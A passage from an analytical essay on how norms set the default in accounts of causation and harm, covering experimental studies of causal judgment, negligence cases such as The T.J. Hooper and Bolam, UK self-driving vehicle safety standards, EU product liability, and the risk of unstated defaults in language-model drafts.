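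Further information can override a default, whichever norm the default comes from. For example, a waiter in New York can expect a tip unless the bill already includes a service charge.

Halpern and Hitchcock combine all these norms in a single ordering because people are often poor at explicit statistics, so they tend to reason from a script of how one ought to behave instead of counting how others do behave. This shortcut can go wrong. They give the example of schools that, less than a century ago, often forced left-handed pupils to write with the right hand, as if a majority's habit were a rule.

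### The withheld tip under each norm

In the tipping case, Beckers and colleagues appeal to all three kinds of norm. American waiters depend on tips, which is a moral consideration. Tips are also common, which is a statistical one, and customers are expected to leave them by convention. In an ordinary American restaurant all three norms support the same default, so the example can't show which of them matters.

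Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the waiter's utility for the evening is 0.6 without the tip and 0.7 with it. Let p be the proportion of customers who tip, all by the same amount. Withholding the tip satisfies H2 and H3, because the tip would have raised the waiter's utility to 0.7. Whether withholding it counts as harm therefore depends on H1, which requires 0.6 to be less than the default utility d.

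If d is the average outcome, then

d = 0.7p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.1p.

This is above 0.6 whenever p is above 0, so if even one customer tips, everyone who doesn't tip counts as causing harm. The result is less absurd when we measure how much harm they cause. By the formula in *Quantifying Harm*, the harm is min(d, 0.7) − 0.6 = 0.1p, which is only 0.001 if one customer in a hundred tips.

If d is the most common outcome, it is 0.7 when more than half of customers tip and 0.6 when fewer than half do. The harm is 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a rise in tipping from 49 to 51 per cent of customers changes the verdict from no harm to harm. If exactly half tip, the two outcomes are equally common and this norm doesn't determine a default.

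If d follows a rule, it does not depend on how many customers tip. It is 0.7 if they ought to tip and 0.6 if they have no such duty. A convention falls between a rule and a frequency, because enough people must tip for others to rely on it, but no exact proportion is required.

The table gives the harm done by a local customer who leaves no tip in four imaginary restaurants.

| Restaurant | Average outcome | Commonest outcome | Rule | Convention |
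|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tips, and nobody expects it | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 in 100 tip; local people expect it of one another, but most customers are tourists | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 90 in 100 tip and staff count on it, although the owner forbids tips | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Nobody tips, although the owner's notice requires it | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Using the average as the default has another odd consequence when tips vary. If seven of ten diners leave $10, two leave nothing and one leaves $60, the average is $13, so a diner who leaves the most common tip falls $3 short. If each dollar adds 0.01 to the waiter's utility, as in an example from *Quantifying Harm*, she harms him by 0.03 even though she did what most people do. A default that is a range, such as the one Beckers and colleagues use for birthday presents, would avoid this.

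Both statistical versions also require choosing a population. The frequency of tipping may differ between the restaurant, the city and this particular customer, so the same act can be normal in one population and abnormal in another. Not tipping is normal for a customer who has never tipped anyone, but it would be strange if his consistency protected him from the charge of harm.

The conventional norm seems to me to fit the waiter best. It explains why he has a complaint in the second restaurant, where the tourists outnumber the people who know the custom, but not in the first. But a convention can be unfair. If customers in some town habitually tip women less than men, and everyone expects it, the convention sets a lower default for a waitress, and only a prescriptive norm can correct it.

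### Norms that presuppose the verdict

Halpern and Hitchcock's objection to using "don't cause problems" as a norm for ranking situations also applies to the corresponding norm for harm, "do no harm", which Beckers and colleagues trace to the Hippocratic oath.

Suppose we set the waiter's default using the norm that customers ought to do no harm. If withholding a tip is a harm, the customer ought to have tipped, so d is 0.7, H1 holds, and withholding the tip is a harm. If withholding a tip is not a harm, the customer broke no norm, so d is 0.6, H1 fails, and withholding the tip is not a harm. Both answers are consistent, and the norm gives no reason to prefer either.

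An account of harm can also be circular because of the reason behind a norm. Suppose the only reason customers ought to tip is that customers who don't tip harm the waiter. The norm then presupposes the verdict that the waiter was harmed, even though anyone can check whether a customer tipped. A better reason would be that the restaurant pays lower wages on the understanding that customers make up the difference, which one can establish without first deciding what counts as harm.

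Norms that mention consequences need not be circular. Applying the norm "Do not take a pen if that would leave the receptionist without one" requires a prediction of what will happen, and the equations of a causal model give that prediction without any judgment about the actual cause. A clinical guideline that tells doctors to ask about allergies can also set a default for a patient who suffers an allergic reaction, but the oath cannot.

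### The missing pens

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate a usable norm with a department's policy on pens, taken from an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, and the receptionist has repeatedly emailed reminders. In practice both groups take pens. One day an assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pen.

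Each participant read the story and rated one statement, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did. The scale ran from −3 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

Both groups usually take pens, so only the policy distinguishes the professor from the assistant. The equations don't distinguish them, since the problem occurs only if both take a pen and each act therefore passes the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the ratings by grading each cause by how normal its witness is. A situation in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one in which only the professor does, so the professor's act has the more normal witness.

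Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7. Halpern and Hitchcock report that the average rating was 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. On this scale, Knobe and Fraser's averages would be 6.2 and 2.8, so the gap shrank from 3.4 points to about 1.5. The gap was still statistically significant, but the professor's rating was almost exactly at the midpoint, meaning that on average these participants neither agreed nor disagreed that the professor caused the problem.

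In a further version, the professor was free to take a pen. The professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different. Each participant rated only one person, so they were not dividing a fixed amount of blame between the two. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that causal judgments are at least partly comparative.

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009) in which the two kinds of norm conflict. Assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors always take them even though they are not allowed to. Most participants still said that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, so the rule outweighed how often each group took pens. In another study, people with opposite moral views on abortion and euthanasia made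 correspondingly opposite causal judgments about the people who carried them out.

These judgments are about causation, and judgments about harm may differ. If the receptionist's default utility is the utility she has when she can write down the message, the professor and the assistant both strictly harmed her, just as the neighbour and the Queen both harmed the homeowner. If instead the professor's default action is to leave the pens alone and the assistant's is to take one, only the professor harmed her.

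### Typical conduct and permitted conduct

The pens story leaves open whether frequency matters at all. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested this in *Following the FAD*, using another of Knobe's stories. "FAD" stands for "folk attribution desideratum", the requirement that a theory of actual causation agree with what people without philosophical training say about particular cases.

A company's computer crashes if two people log in at once. Company policy lets Lauren log in but not Jane. Both log in, and the computer crashes. On a scale from 1 to 7, 72 people rated each woman as a cause of the crash, and Lauren averaged 2.42 and Jane 5.21. When Livengood and colleagues removed the policy from the story, both women scored 2.70. Breaking the policy therefore raised Jane's rating, while following it barely lowered Lauren's.

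Without a policy, nothing in the story makes logging in more normal than not logging in, so on Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering each woman has an acceptable witness and should count as a cause. But people said that neither woman was a cause. In a version that also asked about the computer, people rated the computer 6.44. One could repair the ordering by assuming that logging in is a typical part of the working day, so Livengood and colleagues tested whether typical behaviour makes a difference.

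In this test only Lauren logs in, and the computer crashes if anyone does. One group of participants read nothing about how common logging in was. The other four groups each read that it was typical for Lauren, atypical for her, typical for people in her position, or atypical for them. A second page added information about permission. Participants rated Lauren as a cause after each page.

| Information about frequency | Before permission was mentioned | After |
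|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 5.56 |
| Typical for Lauren | 2.36 | 5.92 |
| Atypical for Lauren | 2.93 | 5.72 |
| Typical for her group | 2.89 | 6.02 |
| Atypical for her group | 2.96 | 5.82 |

Frequency made almost no difference, but permission moved every group from disagreement to agreement. Livengood and colleagues propose dropping statistical norms from such theories, at least for judgments about people. They suggest treating either choice as normal when the rules leave someone free to act or not. They think people who say "Jane caused the crash" mean something close to "Jane is responsible for the crash."

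The wording of the question also seems to matter. The average was 2.70 when the question was whether Lauren "caused" the computer to crash, and 4.03 when it was whether the computer crashed "because" she logged in, so a theory that matches one average may not match the other.

Their suggestion works less well as a default for harm. If every permitted act counts as a default action, nobody who stays within the rules can do harm. The New York customer breaks no law by leaving without a tip, so on this view he does the waiter no harm. To say that he harms the waiter, one has to count the tipping convention as a norm that he violates.

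### When breaking a norm makes someone less of a cause

In the pens and computer stories, the outcome occurs only if two people both act. Icard and colleagues asked what happens when either act would have been enough. They assume that people judge whether C caused E through a three-step procedure, in which they imagine alternative situations and imagine normal ones more often.

1. Imagine a situation in which C either happens or does not. The probability that C happens in it, P(C), is higher the more normal C is, statistically or prescriptively.
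2. If C does not happen, keep the other actual events in place and check whether E would have failed to happen. This tests whether C was necessary.
3. If C happens, let the other events vary according to their own normality and check whether E happens. This tests whether C was sufficient.

The causal strength of C is the proportion of these imagined situations that pass the check:

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

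Suppose that A is the only other candidate cause and that A and C both occurred. If E needs both, C was necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only when A also happens, so its sufficiency is P(A), and its strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). If either event is enough, C was fully sufficient but not necessary, because A would have brought about E anyway. The strength of C is then P(C).

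Now let the professor's taking a pen have a probability of 0.1, because it breaks the rule, and the assistant's a probability of 0.9.

| | Problem needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Professor (0.1) | 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Assistant (0.9) | 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.9 |

The abnormal act is by far the stronger cause when the problem needs both acts, and by far the weaker one when either act is enough.

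If the professor may also take pens and the probability rises to 0.9, the joint case gives both people a strength of 0.91. The professor's strength falls by 0.08 and the assistant's rises by 0.72. The directions match the replication by Sytsma and his colleagues, but the sizes do not, since the ratings there changed by about one point each. The two changes in strength would be equal if the assistant's probability were 0.5. Nobody measured these probabilities, so the measure predicts the direction of an effect much more firmly than its size.

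Icard and colleagues tested the prediction with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one of their four stories, Suzy and Billy both enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector goes off if at least one person is in the room, and in others only if two are. Suzy follows the rules in every version, but in some Billy is in the room when he should not be. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment used unusual events instead of broken rules.

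| | Outcome needs both: norm broken | Outcome needs both: norm kept | Either is enough: norm broken | Either is enough: norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive norm (426 people) | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical norm (370 people) | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The pattern reverses as predicted for both kinds of norm. In the joint cases, the broken rule made a difference of 2.24 points and the unusual event 1.00, though the two experiments used different stories. The second experiment is also weaker, because 110 of its 480 participants failed a comprehension question and were excluded from the analysis.

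The reversal is hard to explain if people call rule-breakers causes because they want to blame them. Billy was just as much at fault when Suzy's presence would have set off the detector anyway, yet his rating fell. Blame may still play a part. In the joint cases, ratings rose least in the one story with a good outcome, in which a car starts. Icard and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

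Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering doesn't predict the reversal either. When either person alone is enough to set off the detector, the witness for Billy being a cause is an empty room. If both people should be there, the empty room is less normal than what happened. If only Suzy should be there, the empty room is more normal in Billy's absence but less normal in Suzy's, so the ordering doesn't rank it against what happened. Billy is therefore not a cause in either version, and the ordering predicts no difference in his ratings.

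The experiment with Lauren alone, in turn, is hard to explain with Icard and colleagues' measure. If her logging in is both necessary and sufficient for the crash, its strength is (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × 1 = 1, however normal it is. The measure therefore correctly implies that frequency makes no difference, but it also implies that whether she had permission makes no difference, and that changed the ratings by about three points. Adding a variable for the computer's fault would make this a case of joint causation, but then frequency should matter as well.

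They also cite a study that found an effect of frequency by asking about a different event. In one version, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2, which is almost certain. In the other, the dice must total more than 11, which is very unlikely. The coin's strength is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 35/36 ≈ 0.99 in the first version and 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/36 ≈ 0.51 in the second. Participants did see the coin as less of a cause when the required dice total was unlikely. Livengood and colleagues reply that the study asked whether Alex won "because of" the coin flip, and they had found that questions using "because" and "caused" can get different answers.

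None of this shows that a harm verdict should match people's causal ratings. Suppose two factories each release enough waste to kill all the fish in a river, and only one has a licence. If the results carry over, people will see the unlicensed factory as less of a cause than they would if it had a licence. A fishing community that wants to know who harmed it has little reason to count a factory's rule-breaking in the factory's favour.

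### The spilled bottle and the decaffeinated coffee

More recent experiments concern double prevention, in which one event prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. In the main example of O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), Mike knocks a bottle off balance in a crowded bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter pushes him and the bottle spills. With M for Mike's knock, J for Jack's attempt and P for Peter's push, the equation for the spill is

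S = min(M, max(1 − J, P)).

All three variables are actually 1. The spill depends on both the knock and the push, but most people see Mike as more of a cause than Peter. Many researchers concluded from such cases that people think of causes as transferring force or energy, which Mike's knock did and Peter's push did not.

O'Neill and colleagues predicted that the preference for Mike would weaken if Jack's catch was normal. Peter's push only matters if Jack would otherwise have caught the bottle, so people who readily imagine the catch should give the push more weight. They divided 626 people among several versions of the story, and each person rated either Mike's knock or Peter's push from 0 to 1. If Jack was a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, Mike scored 0.69 and Peter 0.60. If Jack was slow and could hardly reach it, Mike scored 0.80 and Peter 0.53. There was strong evidence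 that the gap differed between these versions.

A second experiment with five new stories gave a less clear result. In one story, James does paperwork in the morning, which always makes him tired in the afternoon. He orders a coffee, which would keep him awake, but a barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaf. In one version James drinks coffee every day, and in the other he almost never does. Averaged over the stories, the double preventer (here the barista) scored 0.82 and the original cause (the paperwork) 0.67 when the thing prevented was normal. When it was abnormal, they scored 0.71 and 0.73. The evidence that the gap between the two scores changed was only moderate, despite about 2,000 participants (the paper's figures for recruitment, exclusion and analysis do not add up). The stories also differed widely, and one showed a strong preference for the double preventer even when the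 thing prevented was abnormal.

The bottle experiment also offers only qualified support for the measure of Icard and colleagues. It better supports the general idea that people weigh imagined alternatives by their normality. Assuming the measure is correct, O'Neill and colleagues inferred from the ratings how readily people imagined each event. Jack's attempt came out almost the same when it was normal (0.96) as when it was abnormal (0.93). The fit also gave a lower value to Mike's knock (0.40), which the story calls an everyday accident, than to Peter's deliberate push (0.60), which should have been the less normal event. A related measure by Tadeg Quillien, one of the co-authors, gave Jack's attempt 0.95 when normal and 0.74 when abnormal, and fitted somewhat better.

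Whether the barista harmed James depends on the choice of default, as in the case of the waiter's tip. If the default is James's usual afternoon after paperwork, and he almost never drinks coffee, the barista did him no harm because he is no worse off than usual. If the default is what a customer who orders coffee ought to receive, the barista harmed him whatever his habits. The ratings don't show which default people use for harm, since participants weren't asked about it, but the barista's high rating when coffee was unusual suggests that few people would excuse him because James rarely drinks it.

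### Whether norms belong in causation itself

If norms affect what people call a cause, perhaps they are part of what a cause is. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe give the main argument for this view in "Cause and Norm" (2009). They ask why people need the notion of an actual cause. Someone who knows the general causal laws and the details of a situation can predict and explain what happens, and can use the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that judging one event to be the actual cause must serve another purpose, which is to identify a suitable thing to change. The department could have avoided the problem by stopping either person from taking a pen, but stopping the professor enforces its policy, while stopping the assistant would mean changing it.

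On this argument, norms don't distort causal judgment, because a notion of causation without them would be useless for the purpose. Halpern and Hitchcock cite a related argument by Tania Lombrozo, who thinks people look for causal relations that will carry over to other situations, so it makes sense to focus on what makes a difference in normal circumstances.

McDonald accepts the experiments but denies that they support building norms into causation itself. She separates three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that norms influence which alternatives people consider when they judge a cause. The second is that norms are part of people's concept of a cause. The third is that whether something is a cause, not just whether people would call it one, depends on norms. The experiments bear on the first two claims, but the third needs a further argument.

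One such argument is that a theory of causation should agree with people's judgments about cases. McDonald replies that it should also agree with their judgments about what causation is like, and people take causation to be independent of what anybody thinks. A theory that includes moral and conventional norms loses this independence. Choosing among conflicting norms according to human interests does not restore it, and neither does making causation relative to a set of norms, since people made some of those norms.

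Her alternative, causal relativism, holds that causation is relative to a space of possibilities, a set of ways things could have gone differently. In the pens case, people consider a normal space, in which they correct the professor's violation and leave the assistant's conduct as it was. There is no problem once the professor leaves the pens alone, so in this space the professor is a cause and the assistant's act makes no difference. In another space, where the professor takes a pen and the assistant might not, the assistant's act is a cause. Both relations exist in the world, and norms only explain which of them people talk about.

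McDonald also denies that explaining why people have a concept requires showing that it is useful. The concept of an actual cause may come from the way people learn about causes, which relies on cues observable on a single occasion, such as one thing touching another just before it moves. If so, people could have acquired a concept of actual causation without relying on norms, whatever they have since added to it.

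That account fits a rock hitting a window better than it fits the barista, who never touches James and only leaves out the caffeine, or a customer who leaves without tipping. People readily treat such acts and omissions as causes, and they cannot be responding to contact. McDonald can answer that she is explaining how the concept began, not every way people now use it. But that answer still allows Hitchcock and Knobe to say that people's current use of the concept depends on norms.

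The dispute does not change the verdict that the waiter was harmed. Withholding the tip made him worse off on either view, and the norm is used afterwards, to set the default utility. In the pens case, as in the case of the neighbour and the Queen, anyone who wants to hold only the professor to account needs a norm on either view. That norm could be that the policy lets assistants take the pens, or that assistants always take them. In Roxborough and Cumby's version, where assistants have permission but never use it, only the first is available.

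## Who sets the default in courts, clinics and AI regulation

Somebody has to decide that the philosophy department's written policy on pens, or the custom in the waiter's town, sets the default rather than the observed frequency. In the formal accounts the modeller decides, and Halpern and Hitchcock worry in their modelling paper that this gives her too much flexibility. She can make any causal claim false by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every possible witness. They require her to give reasons, which others can attack, but they do not expect the reasons always to single out one correct ranking.

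Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that relies on a system that classifies brain scans more accurately than people do overall. The system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital can agree that a human diagnosis would probably have saved the patient, but the hospital may still argue that using the system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy belong in the comparison. Reasons alone do not settle this dispute. Fischer (2021), in *Actual Causation*, thinks defaults are useful in such disputes because they separate disagreement about causal structure from normative disagreement about which possibilities are relevant. He also doubts that lawyers can find a test of causation that avoids the normative part.

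A court has to decide for the family or for the hospital, so it cannot leave the default open. Halpern and Hitchcock list several sources of legal defaults. In criminal law, legislation can set the default. A seat belt weaker than the legal standard could count as a cause of a death in a crash, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme forces, people would blame the crash. In contract law, the parties set the default by agreeing on terms. In tort law, which covers claims for injury between private parties, courts compare the defendant with a "reasonable person". A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car and hurts a bystander is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too. The scale of fault in the gasoline case is another source.

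### Custom and reasonable care

In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that doing what others in the same trade do is not always enough to count as reasonable. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. The tugs had earlier passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered.

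The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and the evening forecast predicted "fresh to strong" winds. The masters of both tugs had their own radio sets, but neither set worked. Hand therefore had to establish what they would have done with working ones. Four other tows had taken shelter after the milder morning forecast, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done so after hearing the evening one. The lack of working radios was thus a but-for cause of the loss of the barges, because with them the tugs would have been in harbour.

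Whether the lack of a radio was a fault depended on which action counted as the default. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios. If the default is what most tug owners did, the owner of the *Hooper* took the default action, and the harm under the formula of Richens and colleagues is 0. If the default is to supply a working radio, the harm is the loss that shelter would have prevented. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he held that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. A trade "never may set its own tests", he wrote, and courts must ultimately say what care requires.

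Hand did not strictly need to go so far, because he found no custom either way. Some owners had thought radios necessary, so he could say that they were right and the others too slack. The trial judge, by contrast, found radios so common on coastal tugs that they were almost universal, and he treated common usage as a source of the owner's duty, according to a case brief of the 1931 ruling, also titled *The T.J. Hooper*. Both judges held the tugs at fault, but only Hand's reasoning would support that result if no tug had carried a radio.

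If custom does not set the standard, courts need another way to set it. Hand mentioned that a radio set was cheap, fairly reliable and offered great protection, and that a tug with half a mile of barges behind it could hardly manoeuvre. Such remarks suggest what lawyers later called the Hand formula, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Richard Wright's *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* argues that courts seldom mention the formula and that it almost never explains their decisions. By his count, Hand mentioned it in only eleven opinions, between 1938 and 1949, and applied it in none. Wright thinks courts look instead to the rights of the parties and the relationship between them. If he is right, nobody can compute the legal default from costs and probabilities, and the parties have to argue for it.

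### The medical standard of care

English courts have given custom more weight when the defendant is a doctor. John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy in 1954 without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions broke his hips. Some doctors gave relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs had their own risks. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

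Under this test, the medical profession's conventional norms supply the default, which can include more than one action. If responsible doctors accept both giving and withholding the relaxant, a doctor may do either without departing from it. The formula of Richens and colleagues needs one default action, so anyone using it here has to choose between the two, and the legal test doesn't help them choose. A default utility gives a simpler result, but it doesn't determine whether anyone was negligent. If the default is being uninjured, Bolam's broken hips harmed him either way.

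*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a limit. A two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing, and the doctor on call did not come. His breathing then failed, and he suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but only a tube in his airway would have prevented the damage, and she said that she would not have inserted one. Let A be 1 if she attends, I be 1 if she inserts the tube, and D be 1 if the boy suffers brain damage, so that

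D = 1 − I.

On her evidence, I is 0 whether or not she attends, so her absence fails the but-for test. The House of Lords did not treat this as decisive, because a doctor cannot escape liability by saying that she would have made a second negligent mistake. If every competent doctor would have inserted the tube, the equation to use is I = A, and her absence caused the damage. A norm about what someone should do can therefore replace a description of what they would have done inside an equation, as well as rank situations or set a baseline afterwards.

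The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted the tube. The House of Lords held that a court can reject a body of medical opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, but said that this would rarely happen. The opinion supporting the doctor met this test, so the claim failed. The medical profession therefore usually sets the standard of care, though courts can overrule it.

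American courts have occasionally gone further. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court quoted Hand's opinion in a case against eye doctors. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and a woman in her early thirties lost much of her sight. The court held that her doctors should have given her the test, which was simple and harmless, even though they had followed standard practice. In Britain, the Supreme Court rejected professional practice as the standard for disclosing risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Doctors must now tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if most doctors would not mention them.

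### The careful and competent driver

Self-driving cars belong to no profession with established practices, so legislators have had to write a default for them. In Great Britain they based it on human drivers. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

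The two aims use different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some distance average drivers would seriously injure 100 people, careful and competent drivers 40, and a self-driving fleet 60. Replacing average drivers with the fleet would prevent 40 serious injuries, which meets the second aim. It would not meet the first aim, because careful and competent drivers would injure 20 fewer people than the fleet.

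The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) set a safety standard "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The English and Scottish Law Commissions had earlier put forward three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and a driver safer than average. Respondents all agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. In a later consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured the competent and careful driver standard and 39 per cent opposed it.

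Several people objected that this standard is too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The Department cites Waymo's own research, which found that its driverless taxis in the United States had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That figure covers only American roads and compares the taxis with human drivers in general, so it doesn't show how they compare with careful and competent ones. In response to the objection, the Department says that nobody has defined or can measure a higher standard, and that adopting one would depart from a planned international regulation and delay the safety benefits.

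The Department chose ten principles about behaviour, such as responding early to hazards and driving predictably, over a numerical target. A target, for example a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, would have made the standard a statistical norm. The Department rejected this because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable figures, and because collision records are incomplete in some places and arrive too late for a decision on authorisation.

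The tenth principle covers statistical comparisons with human drivers. The data must come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. A prescriptive norm defines the population, and a statistical norm describes how that population drives. The resulting standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, but it still includes whatever careful drivers commonly do badly.

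None of this applies yet. The official legislation website marks section 2 as prospective, meaning it is not in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* notes that the Department still has to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining regulations.

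The standard will also govern permission to drive, not compensation after a crash. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured person can already claim from the vehicle's insurer without proving negligence. The claim requires no comparison with a careful driver, so the default is in effect that the person stays uninjured. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) points out that the Act may not apply to the self-driving taxis that passengers in London have been able to book since 3 September 2026, because these have a safety driver on board who must watch the road.

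### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, the default is the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a product that does not provide it is defective. The test concerns the public at large, so an anxious or reckless buyer does not change the standard. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product.

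The phrase "entitled to expect" makes this a prescriptive norm. People may expect a cheap ladder to wobble and still be entitled to one that doesn't collapse. The phrase could also be circular, since people are arguably entitled to expect a product without defects. The Directive avoids this by listing circumstances that courts must consider, most of which they can establish without first deciding whether the product was defective. These include reasonably foreseeable uses, product safety requirements, the needs of the intended users and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

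A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, so a competitor's improvement does not automatically raise the default. The relevant time for judging a defect is normally when the manufacturer put the product on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product afterwards, for example through software updates, the relevant time is when that control ends.

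The Directive is in force, but it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which also refers to the safety a person is entitled to expect. National courts will decide how much safety that is for a particular product. Under the new Directive, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

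The choice of rule can decide a case. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars and a self-driving car hits her. A careful and competent driver would also have hit her, but better software would have stopped the car in time. If the default action is what the careful driver would have done, the harm is 0. A court applying the EU Directive could instead hold that the public is entitled to expect a machine to use its faster reactions, and the collision would then count against the manufacturer. Under the 2018 Act, the child's family would not need to settle the question.

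### When a language model drafts the verdict

Judges and ministers publish their reasons, so a losing party can find the default and challenge it. When a language model drafts an incident report or a judgment, the default may appear only in the wording. In the tumour case, one draft might read "the system's error cost the patient her life", which takes a human diagnosis as the comparison. Another might read "the patient died of a cancer that the scan did not reveal", which takes the hospital's policy for granted. A reader could accept either sentence as a neutral summary.

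The source of such a default is hard to trace. It could come from the user's prompt, the developer's instructions or the mix of training texts. A model trained mostly on American texts might treat a missing tip as a loss in a country where nobody tips. If a user asks the model for its reasons, it generates a new text, which may not describe what produced the first one.

A draft can also get a legal default wrong. If it merged the two *T.J. Hooper* rulings, a tug owner could conclude that the case made custom the standard, when Hand held the opposite. This is a practical risk, since Justia, a legal publisher that hosts Hand's opinion, warns that AI helped write some of its case summaries and that they may contain errors.

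In *MoCa*, Allen Nie and colleagues (2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers, many of them about norms and causal judgment, and compared language models' answers with people's. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they weighted the underlying factors differently from people. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is little evidence about current ones. It does show that agreement on most verdicts is weak evidence of agreement about defaults. A model that always named the rule-breaker as the cause could match people on the pens story, but it would differ from them on the motion detector that either person alone could set off, where people saw the rule-breaker as less of a cause.

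Matching people's causal ratings would not be enough for a legal verdict, because those ratings follow norms that a court may have to ignore. In negligence law, a court must sometimes reject a practice that nearly everyone follows. The person who signs the verdict can at least require the draft to state its default utility or default action, and the norm behind it, in a separate sentence that others can dispute.

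AI models can also affect the default before anyone applies it. The Department for Transport has said it may use AI to analyse the responses to its consultation. If the analysis grouped people who want a higher standard with those who merely support safe vehicles, it would understate the opposition to the proposed default.

### Stakes, challenges and revisions

These arrangements differ in who can challenge a default and in how it changes.

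| Arrangement | Who decides | Kind of norm | Who can contest it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade custom as the standard | The trade | Conventional | Mainly its own members | When practice changes |
| Negligence after *Hooper* | Court | Prescriptive, with custom as evidence | Either party, including on appeal | Case by case |
| English medical negligence | Doctors, with the court as a check | Conventional | A patient with expert evidence | When medical opinion or a higher court changes it |
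| UK self-driving vehicles | Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval | Prescriptive, with human data as evidence | Anyone, during a consultation | When the government revises the principles |
| EU product liability | National court | Prescriptive | Injured person or manufacturer | Case by case |
| A model's unreviewed draft | Nobody in particular | Often unstated | A reader who notices it | Possibly with each new model or prompt |

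When custom sets the default, the people whose practice forms the custom gain from a low standard. A tug owner saved the price of a radio, while the coal's owners bore part of the loss. AI developers' policies that refer to competitors raise a similar concern. In medicine, patients have the most to lose and no part in forming the practice, although doctors also have reasons to want a safe one.

The UK procedure gives more people a say, though not equal influence. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State must consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety, but chooses which ones. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports the proposed standard and prefers behaviours to numerical targets. It argues that a standard in line with international rules will lower the cost of entering the market. Clinch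 and Chamberlayne's *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* sets out the law firm Stewarts' request for firmer duties. The draft has vehicles "seek" to minimise risk, and Stewarts wants them to take active steps to do so. It also considers "be considerate around" too weak a phrase for the treatment of vulnerable road users. It concedes that the firmer duty on risk may be too ambitious for the first years.

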